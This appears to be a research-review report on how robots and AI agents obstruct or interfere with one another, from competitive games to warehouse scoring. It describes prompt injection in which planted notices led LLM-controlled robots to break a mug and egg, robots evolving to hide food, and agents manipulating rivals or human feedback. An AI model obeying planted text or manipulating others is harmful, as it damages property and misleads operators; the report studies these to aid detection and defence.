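| With random stops | 73.29% | 46.67% | 50% |
| With recorded starting points | 75.67% | 53.33% | 66.67% |
| With both | 72.08% | 66.67% | 76.67% |

In the competition columns, the success rate is the sum of both teams' win rates. A value of 66.67% therefore means that one of the teams finished in two-thirds of the matches and neither team finished in the rest. Each Gazebo figure comes from 30 matches, so an increase from 43.33% to 66.67% means that 20 matches were finished instead of 13.

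These percentages measure how often a building was finished, not how much obstruction occurred. A robot that stopped its rival without helping its own team finish would lower the rate. The percentages also don't cover the physical robots. Zhao and colleagues use "Sim2Real" to mean the step from one simulator to the other, and they give no success rate for the real arena.

The game also encouraged obstruction. It was one block short and only one team could win, so a team could directly protect its own chance of the reward by stopping the other. The experiment is good evidence that wheeled robots can learn to obstruct opponents under these conditions and can do so on real hardware. It doesn't show how likely this behaviour is when both teams have enough blocks.

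### Earlier simulations: removing rivals and locking objects away

Gathering, the apple-collecting game from 2017, can be used to test scarcity without a zero-sum reward, because each agent scores only its own apples. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* varies how long an apple takes to grow back and how long an agent stays out of play after two hits from a rival's beam. Agents trained for 40 million steps under each combination. The paper measures aggression as the number of times agents fired divided by the time both were in play.

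Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

Agents that gave more weight to later rewards (a higher γ) were also more aggressive, because firing took time and brought more apples only later, once the rival was gone. This was not true when apples were so plentiful that they grew back faster than one agent could collect them, since removing a rival then gained nothing.

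Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so it takes a network with more capacity. A more capable robot therefore won't necessarily obstruct less. But agents trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because practice helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

The researchers then matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones. In most settings where individual and shared interests clashed, the results formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did better by attacking, whatever the other did, but both did worse when both attacked than when neither did. When both attacked, they tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time to collect apples alone.

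*Beyond Scalar Rewards* tests policies written by language models on two games, Gathering and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and agents have a penalty beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the target. A score that subtracted more than 1/50 of the rival's points from the agent's own would therefore reward firing the beam.

A robot can also hold back a rival by removing things it needs. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. Seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, during which nobody scored. Agents could grab objects and lock them in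 place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Handling objects earned no reward in itself.

The tactics developed in stages:

1. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
2. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb over the walls using ramps.
3. After another 10 million, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area before the seekers could move, and locked them there.
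4. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had found a way around this. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulator.
5. The hiders responded by locking every spare box before they built.

In stages 3 and 5, the hiders locked objects they didn't need, just to keep them from the other team. Two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and three locked 36% more. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a robot that moves empty crates to a far corner when no job calls for it.

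The score alone didn't reliably show what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues followed the stages by counting how many objects agents moved and locked. Logs of object movements would also help on a real site, though Baker and colleagues warn that the total distance moved doesn't show where the objects went.

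### Winning by upsetting the other robot's behaviour

A robot can also make a rival fail without blocking it or taking anything from it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to beat one particular opponent, the victim, whose policy stayed fixed. These adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as the victims, which had practised through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

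In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a second humanoid tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over even though the blocker never touched it.

To find out why the adversary beat the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner could no longer react to the adversary and won 99% of games, so the adversary's success had depended on what the runner perceived. The same change made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. An unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough to make the runner fail, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

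The tactic had limits. In simulated sumo wrestling, where an agent that falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did much worse against four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies gave it fewer joint positions to manipulate. All the victims received their opponent's exact joint positions as numbers, so a robot with a camera might react differently.

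Retraining the runner cut the first adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary lay down and tripped the runner, so fixing the runner's confused reaction to the first adversary had only led the next one to use ordinary physical obstruction.

On a real site, tripping would produce contact readings. Because the first tactic produces none, an inspector would see only that robot 2 keeps falling or stopping when robot 1 is nearby.

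### Racing and football on real robots

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones in simulation and then raced 32-gram drones through real gates with no further training. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the rival, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It lost only 0.1 points per time step of contact and 2 for a final crash, although a crashed drone also could not score again.

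In one real race, the leading drone flew a wide line into a gate and forced its rival outwards into the gate's frame. The reward had no term for blocking. The same policy flew a safer line when the rival had already crashed, which suggests that the wide line was a response to the rival. But Pasumarti and colleagues chose this single manoeuvre as an illustration and don't report how often their drones blocked. They ran only three real races for each pair of policies.

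The drones flew more slowly once their rival had crashed. On the harder track, their top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second, and their speed at the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. An operator who tests such a robot alone may therefore underestimate how fast it can go.

The same races included serious interference that the drones had not been trained to produce. A policy trained with a different reward flew erratically on the real drones and disrupted the better policy in all three of their races. The better drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, when both rushed for the central gate. All three races ended in draws. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the erratic flying to poor transfer from simulation, so the crashes were closer to congestion than to aimed interference.

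In football, blocking developed despite a penalty that should have discouraged it. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes four-legged robots trained to play two attackers against one defender. Late in training, one attacker learned to stand in the defender's path while its teammate went around behind them and passed the ball forward. After that, the defender could hardly reach the ball.

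The rewards suggest why a robot would learn to block. A robot lost 3 points for being too close to another robot, but it lost 5 if an opponent was close to the ball. If both penalties applied in full at once, a robot that kept the defender off the ball by standing next to it would lose 3 points but avoid losing 5. Goals were worth far more, at 1,000 points for scoring and −1,000 for conceding, so blocking could also earn points by leading to a goal.

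Su and colleagues also used a rule that stopped a robot from walking towards another if a collision was predicted. This limited pushing but still let a robot stand in another's way. They later ran matches with real robots on a 10-by-8-metre field, where they showed passes and interceptions, but their example of the blocking manoeuvre comes from training in simulation.

A slower robot can considerably delay a faster one by blocking it. Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, designed a controller to hold back a faster car. In simulation, it increased the faster car's average overtaking time from 8.8 to 14.6 seconds. Because the controller was designed to block, the result doesn't show whether robots would discover blocking by themselves.

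Forceful contact appears in recent work mainly in tasks that call for it. In the simulated AntSumo game of *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), a four-legged agent wins by pushing its opponent out of the arena. *RoboStriker* (2026) applies competitive training to humanoid boxing. These robots learn to use force because the rules reward it, so their behavior is weak evidence that a delivery robot would start pushing others.

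### How far games resemble workplaces

Scarcity is the condition workplaces share most often. A site may have one charger, one narrow aisle or too few orders late in the evening. But scarcity comes and goes in a warehouse, whereas the craft arena was always one block short. The Gathering results suggest that the reward for obstruction would vary with the workload, so a trial on a busy day, with enough jobs for every robot, could miss an incentive that appears on a quiet night.

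Scoring that rewards a rival's loss is built into football, racing and hide-and-seek, but it is less common at work. A warehouse has it only if the operator ranks robots or subtracts one robot's result from another's. If the operator does neither, Gathering is the better comparison, because its agents were rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves.

The amount of training is another difference. The craft robots' policies trained for 3 million steps. At one action per second, a single robot would need about 35 days of continuous operation to match that, and well over a year to match the 40 million steps used in Gathering. A robot that learns only on the job is therefore unlikely to learn obstruction quickly. Training in simulation is much faster, and the risk then depends on whether the simulator contains rivals and how those rivals affect the reward.

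How well agents learn to compete also depends on the opponents they train against. *KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a physical platform for competitive learning, compared several ways of choosing opponents from an agent's earlier versions. Training against only the best earlier version was unstable because the opponents weren't varied enough, while drawing from a mixed pool produced competent players. Hide-and-seek agents also needed large amounts of data per update, and runs with the smallest batches never reached the stage where hiders locked the ramps.

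A robot may need much less training to obstruct another robot that never adapts. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries needed relatively little training to beat victims whose policies were frozen, and the researchers note that operators of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it. A warehouse that places a new, learning robot beside an older fleet with fixed behaviour would give the new robot the same kind of stable target.

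Game-playing robots also receive a lot of information about their rivals. A motion-capture system told each drone where the other was, and the four-legged robots broadcast their positions to one another. A warehouse robot that registers everything in its way as an obstacle can't pursue a particular rival, but it could still learn that stopping in a certain place raises its score.

Most games end when somebody wins, so a robot that has won by blocking its rival has no more work to do. A warehouse robot that parks in a rival's way loses picks of its own for as long as it stays there. A traffic controller may also order it to move, and staff may notice if it doesn't. The published rewards for the craft arena and the drone races don't penalize blocking itself, whereas a warehouse operator can forbid it.

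For these reasons, nobody can use the games to estimate how often workplace robots obstruct one another, especially as the studies with real robots don't give a rate even for the games. The most comparable workplace would be one whose robots trained together in simulation, each rewarded for its own jobs, and then shared a building with too few orders. Gathering has a similar reward and the craft arena has similar machines, but none of these experiments has both.

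## Interference through sensors, messages, scores and learning signals

One robot can lower another's measured performance without blocking its path. In the warehouse aisle, robot 2 finds items with its camera and exchanges messages with other robots. A scanner counts what it delivers, and if robot 2 is still learning, its reward determines which behaviour it repeats. False information at any of these points can cause robot 2 to make fewer picks or lose credit for picks it made.

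Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers programmed one agent to do harm. Such experiments measure how much damage is possible, but not how often a robot would learn the behaviour by itself. In one older study, though, robots evolved to hide food from one another without anyone programming them to.

### Camouflage

In a camouflage attack, the attacker changes how an object looks but not the object itself. In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues compare it with an attack that gives each victim its own false observations. Camouflage is more limited, since all the robots that look at a disguised object see much the same thing. It is also more practical, because the attacker doesn't need access to the robots' sensors.

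In one small abstract game, two victims moved around a ring of three positions while attackers changed which way round the ring appeared to be. This camouflage cut the victims' calculated expected reward to 34.4% of normal, compared with 33.1% when each victim saw its own false picture. In another game, attackers disguised their own positions on a board of nine squares. The victims kept 39.0% of their normal reward under camouflage and 16.7% when they saw individual false pictures. These games had no robots or camera images, and the attackers knew the victims' policies, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a warehouse.

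The effect can continue after the disguise ends. In another calculation, two agents learned while appearances were false at one of seven time steps, then acted on what they had learned once everything looked normal again. From one starting position, their expected reward was about 28.5% lower than if they had trained without false appearances.

Robots can't expose a disguise by comparing what they see, because they all see the same false appearance. They need a source that the disguise doesn't affect, such as a range sensor, a weight reading or a map of where the shelves stand. This matters most when a robot's reward depends on its camera, because the disguise then corrupts the reward too. This is what Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering, except that another agent does it.

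### Misleading trails in a swarm

Robots can also leave information for one another where they travel. Ants do this with pheromone, a scent that fades over time, and designers of robot swarms have copied the method for tasks such as exploring and planning routes. In *Hacking the Colony*, Aswale, López and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,024 ants that left one kind of trail on the way out from the nest and another on the way back from food. An ant looking for food tended to follow the strongest food trail it detected.

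A few of the ants, called detractors, left food trails that led to no food, and the other ants couldn't tell these from real ones. When the false trails never faded, four detractors, or 0.39% of the colony, cut the food collected per honest ant to 5% of normal. When the false trails faded more than about five times as fast as real ones, it took a much larger share of detractors to do any harm.

The detractors left the homeward trails alone, so honest ants that found food still brought it home. All the damage came before an ant reached the food. An operator who logs each stage of a job separately can use a pattern like this to find where false information enters.

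The results on fading suggest another check for robots that mark their trails on a shared digital map. The map software can delete every mark after a fixed time, whichever robot left it. Aswale and colleagues tested a different defence, in which honest ants put a warning scent on top of food trails and others ignore a trail wherever the warning is stronger. This reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. They also note that a malfunctioning robot could leave the same misleading trails, so a false trail isn't evidence that another robot gained from it.

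### Robots that evolved to hide food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied robots that accidentally gave away useful information. Groups of ten competed for food in a small arena, and each robot could emit blue light that the others could see with their cameras. The robots' behaviour evolved over many generations. More successful controllers were more likely to supply the next generation, with small random changes.

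Within a few generations, the robots became good at finding food while emitting light at random. Robots that found the food stayed near it, so even random light could reveal where it was. Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that by about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never emitted light near food, and around 10% did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly drawn to light, and another third moved away from it.

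A robot loses almost nothing by staying dark, so c is close to zero. By the break-even rule for scarce jobs, the robot benefits as soon as it gets even a little of the food that others miss. The benefit shrinks as more robots go dark near food, because the light then reveals less about where food is. This may be why some robots kept emitting light.

An operator who keeps the best-scoring policies and copies them to the rest of the fleet runs a similar process. Concealment can spread this way without any reward for deceiving others. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, draws on related robot experiments to suggest that functionally deceptive behaviour may emerge at low levels of complexity.

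Hiding information is less clearly interference than leaving a false trail. Robot 2 may find fewer items than it did when robot 1 shared what it knew, but robot 1 has not damaged anything. An operator who wants the information shared can have fixed software report each robot's position and the items it has found, so that the learned policy can't control the report.

### Planted instructions

A language model that controls a robot may obey instructions it reads in ordinary text, such as a sign on a wall. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested it in a simulated kitchen, where one language model planned and chose the actions of up to three robots. The researchers planted instructions to break a mug and an egg. They put some in the task description and others in the robot's observations, as if the robot had read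 them on a notice.

In one task, a robot working alone had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. In 19 of 20 runs, it broke the mug before trying to put it away. Once the mug was broken, the robot could complete at most two-thirds of the task.

The average number of items put away can fail to reflect this damage. Without planted text, the robot put away 60% of the items on average and finished the whole task in 4 of 10 runs. In one version of the attack, which worded the text as a kitchen notice, all five runs ended with two of the three items in the fridge, so the average rose to 67% even though no run finished the task.

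The instructions could also spread between robots. The system normally sends all the robots' observations to the model in one request. When the instructions appeared only in the first robot's observations, the second robot took part in the breaking in all five runs, and in three of five when Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the test. When they appeared only in the second robot's observations, the first robot never took part. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the first robot's observations coming first in the request. Order alone may not explain the difference, because the model reads the whole request before it chooses any robot's action.

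In the first of these tests, the robot whose observations contained the planted text performed an average of 0.6 harmful actions, while the second robot performed 2.0, so anyone relying on a log of actions would have traced the harm to the wrong robot. Checking only that the task was finished would also have missed the harm in 13 of 30 runs with planted text and more than one robot, because the team did the harm and still finished its task.

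Sending a separate request for each robot stopped this spread in all five runs, but the first robot still followed the text in its own observations. In one of five runs, text written to exploit the robots' shared memory led the second robot to do harm after it had finished its own work. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend tracing each harmful action back to the input that led to it.

The experiment covered one kitchen and one small language model from 2024, with five runs for each version of the attack. The researchers planted the text themselves, inserting it directly into the model's input. Less of it would get through a real camera that misreads signs. Writing on a rival robot's casing or on a package might reach a model the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

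### Scanners, tags, cameras and logs

The planted text could not change the scores in this experiment, because Nagaraja and colleagues took them from a separate program that read the true state of the simulator. The robots' software includes a language-model module that judges whether work is finished, but they did not use it for scoring because it can be wrong and text planted in the task description reaches it too. A warehouse has no program that can read its true state, and its scores come from equipment that other robots can get close to.

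| Equipment | What a rival could cause | Effect on the record | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner at the conveyor | An item passes without a reading | Too few picks for robot 2 | Count the items again at the packing station |
| Tags on items or robots | A tag is hidden or in the wrong place | Picks missing, or credited to another robot | Compare credited picks with each robot's record of lifts |
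| Camera | A blocked or misleading view | Missed picks, or picks that never happened | Add a second viewpoint and treat blocked periods as missing data |
| Log | Entries are missing, late or wrong | Any of these errors | Copy entries at once to a store that no robot can edit |

The table is based on how such equipment works, not on observed cases. In the experiments described here, no physical robot falsified another's recorded score. The closest cases are REALab's simulated agents, which carried off the blocks that stored their own reward, and the Threadless members who gave their rivals unfairly low ratings.

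Comparing the scanner's total with the number of items that reach the packing station will catch some errors. Suppose robot 1 gives up one pick and keeps the scanner from reading 15 of robot 2's items. The scanner records 53 picks for robot 1 and 39 for robot 2, a total of 92, but 107 items reach the packing station. The gap of 15 shows that the record is wrong, but not which robot lost credit or why, since a dirty scanner lens could leave the same gap.

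Checking the total won't reveal the error if robot 1 receives credit for the 15 items. The record then shows 68 picks for robot 1 and 39 for robot 2, which add up to the correct total of 107. The operator would have to compare the credits with another record, such as a count of each gripper's lifts, which would show only 53 for robot 1. This works only if robot 1 can't alter both records.

### Rewards that robots pay one another

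Some learning methods let robots change one another's rewards on purpose, so that they learn to cooperate. One of these is LIO, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Robot j's reward at each step is then

rewardⱼ = envⱼ(s, a) + Σ payᵢⱼ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where:

- envⱼ(s, a) is the reward from the task itself, given the state s and everybody's actions a;
- payᵢⱼ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the incentive that robot i pays robot j, based on what i observes and what the others do;
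- the sum includes every robot i except j.

An incentive can be positive or negative. Robot j first adjusts its policy to increase its combined reward. Robot i then works out how j's new policy affects i's own task reward, and adjusts its incentives to increase that reward minus a penalty for giving them. Incentives help robot i only by changing what robot j learns, so the channel that supports cooperation also lets a hostile robot interfere.

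Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, tested what such a robot could do in a game called Escape Room. One robot earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if enough other robots pull a lever, and moving costs 1 point. With two robots, neither wants to be the one at the lever. If the other robot pays it 2 points to pull, it ends up 1 point ahead. Nikkhoo and colleagues simulated three versions of the game:

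- two robots, with one needed at the lever, so both must take part;
- four robots, with three needed at the lever, so all must take part;
- four robots, with two needed at the lever, which leaves one spare.

In one test, a robot kept giving the others rewards but ignored the rewards they gave it. It earned more than its teammates, but the team also learned faster. A team of two robots reached the best result after 12,500 rounds of training instead of 20,000, and a team with a spare robot reached it after 10,500 instead of 14,000. A later paper suggests that a robot that doesn't respond to incentives behaves more predictably, which makes it easier for the others to adapt to. An operator who looked only at the team's results would see the improvement but miss that one robot was taking most of the benefit.

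Another robot gave the others a constant reward of 50 points, five times the 10 points they could earn by leaving. The team sometimes succeeded in the first 1,800 rounds, while the robots were still trying things out, but its success rate ended near zero. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the constant reward outweighed all others and left the robots with no reason to change their behaviour. The robots may also have failed because they earned more by staying. If the rewards stopped when a robot left, each extra step in the room would have earned it another 50 points.

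In the other two tests, the hostile robot interfered through its own actions, either standing idle or acting to reduce its own reward, including the incentives it received. In both tests, the success rate fell to zero when the task needed every robot. When there was a spare, the other three still reached the best possible result. The hostile robot gained nothing by harming the team, so these are stress tests rather than examples of aimed interference. A broken-down robot would have much the same effect as the idle one.

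### An attack that adapts

The extended version by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also called *PIMbot*, trains one robot to combine false incentives with disruptive actions. One part of the robot's objective is its own return, minus the others' average return and a penalty for the incentives it gives. Another part pushes the team's total reward up or down, depending on the setting. The method keeps adjusting the weight of each part.

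The first part is a relative score. With two robots, it gives the other robot's result a weight of λ = 1. The same formula raised robot 1's score by 10 when it parked in the aisle. The experiment therefore tests how much harm a robot can do when its training rewards harm, not whether a robot rewarded only for its own work would behave the same way.

Li and colleagues tried the attack on Reciprocators, a 2024 learning method that builds reciprocity into agents' rewards. The attack cut teams' success rate in Escape Room games from 80–90% to near zero when all four robots had to take part, and to below 30% when there was a spare. The spare gave much less protection here than in the earlier tests, where it fully protected the team from an idle member. This comparison is only approximate because the two sets of tests used different learning methods.

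The attack also cut Reciprocators' success rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma from about 90% to below 10%. It had little effect on agents using LIO in a version of the same game, so the damage depends on how the victims learn.

All these success rates come from simulation. Li and colleagues also ran the policies on a small computer of the kind robots carry, while the simulated world ran elsewhere, to measure computing load and temperature. They report no success rates for physical robots.

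Both papers suggest safeguards but don't test them. Li and colleagues recommend limits on incentives for each step and each game, authenticated messages, and a tamper-evident log of incentives and important actions. They also recommend that robots do some exploration that doesn't depend on incentives. In Escape Room, a limit of 10 points would have blocked the incentives of 50 points, but it wouldn't stop a robot from ignoring incentives or standing idle. Authentication can prove which robot sent an incentive but not that the incentive was honest, and the hostile robot in these experiments was a genuine member of the team.

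### Manipulating the person who gives feedback

A robot may also learn from people, for instance from a worker who marks its routes as good or bad. Suppose robot 1 crowds the worker whenever robot 2 takes the shortest route, and the worker starts marking that route as bad. Robot 2 then learns to avoid the route because of what robot 1 did, even though robot 1 sent it no signal.

Ward and colleagues describe this problem with their two vaccine teams. They say an agent has an incentive to influence something if that thing would have been different had the agent not followed its best strategy. If the thing is another agent's action, and the influence leaves that agent worse off, they call it a manipulation incentive. This definition also covers side effects, so it is broader than aimed interference and can include congestion. If robot 1's best route happens to force robot 2 into a detour, that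 would count as manipulation even though robot 1 gains nothing from the detour.

In the vaccine game, each team can make 90 doses of one type of vaccine or 50 of each. A team's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of doses of each type. The weight θ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the team's human values the first type. The human knows θ, but the AI assistant has to infer it, so one assistant's threat to destroy all the vaccines can distort what the other learns.

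Under the proposed remedy, the Shared Value Prior, assistants assume that all the humans want similar things, meaning that the two values of θ differ by less than some small number ε. In this game, an ε of 1/18 or less is enough. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to either human. Making 90 of the first type is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only when θ is above 5/9, and making 90 of the second type is worth more than 50 only when θ is below 4/9.

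Suppose the two humans say they prefer different types. One value of θ is then above 1/2 and the other below. If the values differ by less than 1/18, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so making 50 of each type is best for both teams. An assistant that assumes the values are this close can learn what its own human wants from the other human's honest answer. A threat would destroy that information, so the assistant does better by leaving the other human alone.

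The remedy's assumption may be false, and for robots from competing companies it often would be. Even if it is true, controlling the other human may be worth more than the information. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the benefit is temporary, because an assistant that has learned all it can about its own reward no longer needs to observe the other human. Ward agreed that this was a problem and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the remedy, though he still thought it was the right type of solution.

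The possibility of manipulation can also make honest feedback less useful. Ward and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, in which the manipulator can make a person behave in any way and has no preference about which people it steers towards which behaviour. An observer then can't learn anything about what people want by watching them. Even if no manipulation occurs, an observer who can't rule it out has the same problem. An operator can reduce this doubt by recording which robots were nearby when a worker gave feedback, and by collecting some feedback while robot 1 is elsewhere.

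## Measuring one robot's effect on another's score and telling aimed interference from congestion

In the warehouse aisle, robot 2 makes 21 fewer picks an hour beside a parked robot 1 than it does alone, but it would lose 6 of those from ordinary sharing anyway. An operator who suspects obstruction therefore needs to know how many picks a robot would lose beside another robot that was working normally.

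### How much robots lose by sharing space

Goldberg and Matarić, in *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, had four small wheeled robots collect metal pucks in an enclosure of 11 by 14 feet and deliver them to one corner. The experiment followed their earlier paper, *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers* (1997). A trial ended when the robots had delivered 14 of the 27 pucks, and each of three control programs had five trials:

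- Under the basic program, every robot searched and delivered independently.
- Under the pack program, all the robots searched at once, but only one could deliver at a time. The others waited, and the highest-ranked went first.
- Under the caste program, three robots dropped their pucks near the corner and a fourth took them the rest of the way.

| Program | Time to finish | Collisions between robots | Share of time spent avoiding things |
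|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 549 seconds | 16.4 | 27% |
| Pack | 1,081 seconds | 12.6 | 22% |
| Caste | 1,447 seconds | 20.0 | 32% |

The pack program had the fewest collisions but took about twice as long as the basic one. Its robots spent part of the time with their motors off, waiting for radio messages or for their turn, and a collision count misses that lost time. Collisions are also a poor measure of severe crowding. Goldberg and Matarić note that robots packed too tightly to move would register no interference on their measure. A map of collisions does show where robots clash, which in the basic program was mostly near the delivery corner. To measure how much one robot lowers another's score, an operator should compare picks.

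The loss also depends on the number of robots and the layout of the space. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, modelled identical robots that collect objects. Adding robots raised the group's total less than proportionally, so each robot's own result fell. When the robots also had to carry the objects home, there was a best group size. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute a difference between two such studies to the position of the home area, because robots crowd more around a home at the edge of the arena than around one in the middle. A robot's picks per hour can therefore fall because the operator added a robot or moved the conveyor, and a baseline from before the change no longer applies.

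Narrow passages make crowding worse. In *Toward Task Capable Active Matter*, Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022) had three robots dig pellets from the end of a tunnel one and a half robot lengths wide, which grew longer as they dug. The researchers compared three rules in three-hour trials. Under the first, robots always pressed on. Under the second, a robot that met another turned back 80% of the time. Under the third, adaptive rule, a robot became more likely to enter the tunnel after a trip that brought back pellets and less likely after a failed one, and these changes grew as the tunnel got longer.

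The adaptive robots dug the most, and the time they spent in contact fell from over 15% to about 5%. Their workloads were also unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, compared with 0.06 when robots just turned back (0 means all robots work equally). An operator who ranked the adaptive robots by trips would have ranked low the ones whose resting kept the tunnel clear. The exact figures are uncertain because each rule had three trials.

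Two robot arms can stall even when both are working as designed. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, controlled two arms as if springs pulled each one towards its target and pushed it away from the other. Where their paths crossed, the pull and the push could cancel out. In one run, both arms stopped after 25 seconds and had not finished placing two blocks after 150 seconds. Once a rule decided which arm went first, they completed the task. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that randomly chosen straight paths would cross 28.4% of the time with two arms and 61.2% with three. Those figures would equal the rate of stalls only if every crossing caused a stall.

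Right-of-way rules alone can determine whether robots succeed. In *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments*, Moraes, Nunes and colleagues (2026) simulated two mobile robots in an area four metres square and ran 100 trials of each combination in the table.

| Situation | No coordination | Robot 1 always goes first | Rule depends on loads and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
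| Narrow shared aisle | All succeeded, 14.4 seconds | All failed | All succeeded, 30.6 seconds |
| Crossing | All failed | All succeeded, 21.4 seconds | All succeeded, 21.4 seconds |
| Blocked path | All failed | All failed | All succeeded, 19.8 seconds |

Robots without coordination were fastest in the aisle, but neither gave way, and every trial counted as a conflict. No robot in these trials would have gained from the other's failure. The simulation changed little between trials except the starting positions, so the results hardly varied. A real aisle would be less predictable.

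### Stand-offs and pile-ups on the street

Delivery robots also block one another on pavements. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Camron Bridgford, who worked on a delivery-robot pilot programme, describes seeing two robots in Miami block each other until one backed out. Futurism reports a similar stand-off in Hollywood, near emergency workers who were treating a man. Both robots appeared to belong to Serve Robotics, and one backed out after half a minute.

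A bigger jam happened in Chicago on 31 August 2026, when at least a dozen robots from the company Coco crowded together on a pavement. It cleared within minutes, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at the same time as they left their station.

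Nothing in these accounts suggests that one robot gained from another's delay. They also give no delivery times, so we can't tell how much the jams affected any robot's metric. Coco's explanation fits congestion, but an outsider would need the route logs to check it.

### The three-run test

An operator with access to the robots can measure these losses directly by running robot 2 under three conditions:

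1. Robot 2 works alone, which gives the solo baseline.
2. Robot 2 works beside a neutral partner, meaning one that gains nothing from robot 2's losses.
3. Robot 2 works beside robot 1 as trained.

| Condition | Robot 2's picks per hour | Loss since the previous condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | – |
| With a neutral partner | 54 | 6, from congestion |
| With robot 1 as trained | 39 | 15, from robot 1's policy |

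Everything else should stay the same, including robot 2's software, the layout and the supply of jobs. Robot 2 shouldn't learn during the test, because then its results would also depend on the order of the runs. The operator should count items at the packing station as well as at the scanner, to tell whether robot 2 delivered fewer items or only got credit for fewer.

The neutral partner is the hardest part to get right. Even a partner rewarded only for its own picks can gain from robot 2's losses when jobs are scarce, so the operator needs enough jobs for both robots during both the partner's training and the test. The partner should also have the same body and speed as robot 1 and make about as many trips as a normally working robot. A partner that rarely enters the aisle would cause too little congestion, and the operator would attribute too much of robot 2's loss to robot 1's policy.

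Even a careful test doesn't show that the 15 picks are aimed interference, because a robot can learn habits that harm others while it pursues only its own reward. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* finds that robots that learn to spend less of their own time on collisions can lower the output of the whole swarm. Robot 1 might likewise have learned to park where it does just to be near its next shelf.

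### Why the partner needs retraining

If robot 1 is no longer learning, an operator can't find out whether the scoring scheme caused the loss by switching robot 1's score from "own picks minus robot 2's" to "own picks" and running the robots again. The score shaped robot 1's policy during training, but the finished policy doesn't use the score to choose actions, so robot 1 will park as before and robot 2 will make 39 picks again.

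The operator has to train a new robot 1 under the changed score, with enough jobs for both robots, and then repeat the third run. If robot 2 makes 54 picks, the old score probably caused all 15 lost picks. If it makes 49, the old score caused 10, and the other 5 have another cause. If it still makes 39, something else puts robot 1 in the way, and the loss counts as congestion.

One new policy isn't enough, because training involves chance. Suppose the operator trains five policies under each score and measures robot 2's picks beside each one:

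| Robot 1's score in training | Robot 2's picks beside each policy | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Own picks minus robot 2's | 39, 41, 38, 54, 40 | 42.4 |
| Own picks | 53, 55, 54, 52, 54 | 53.6 |

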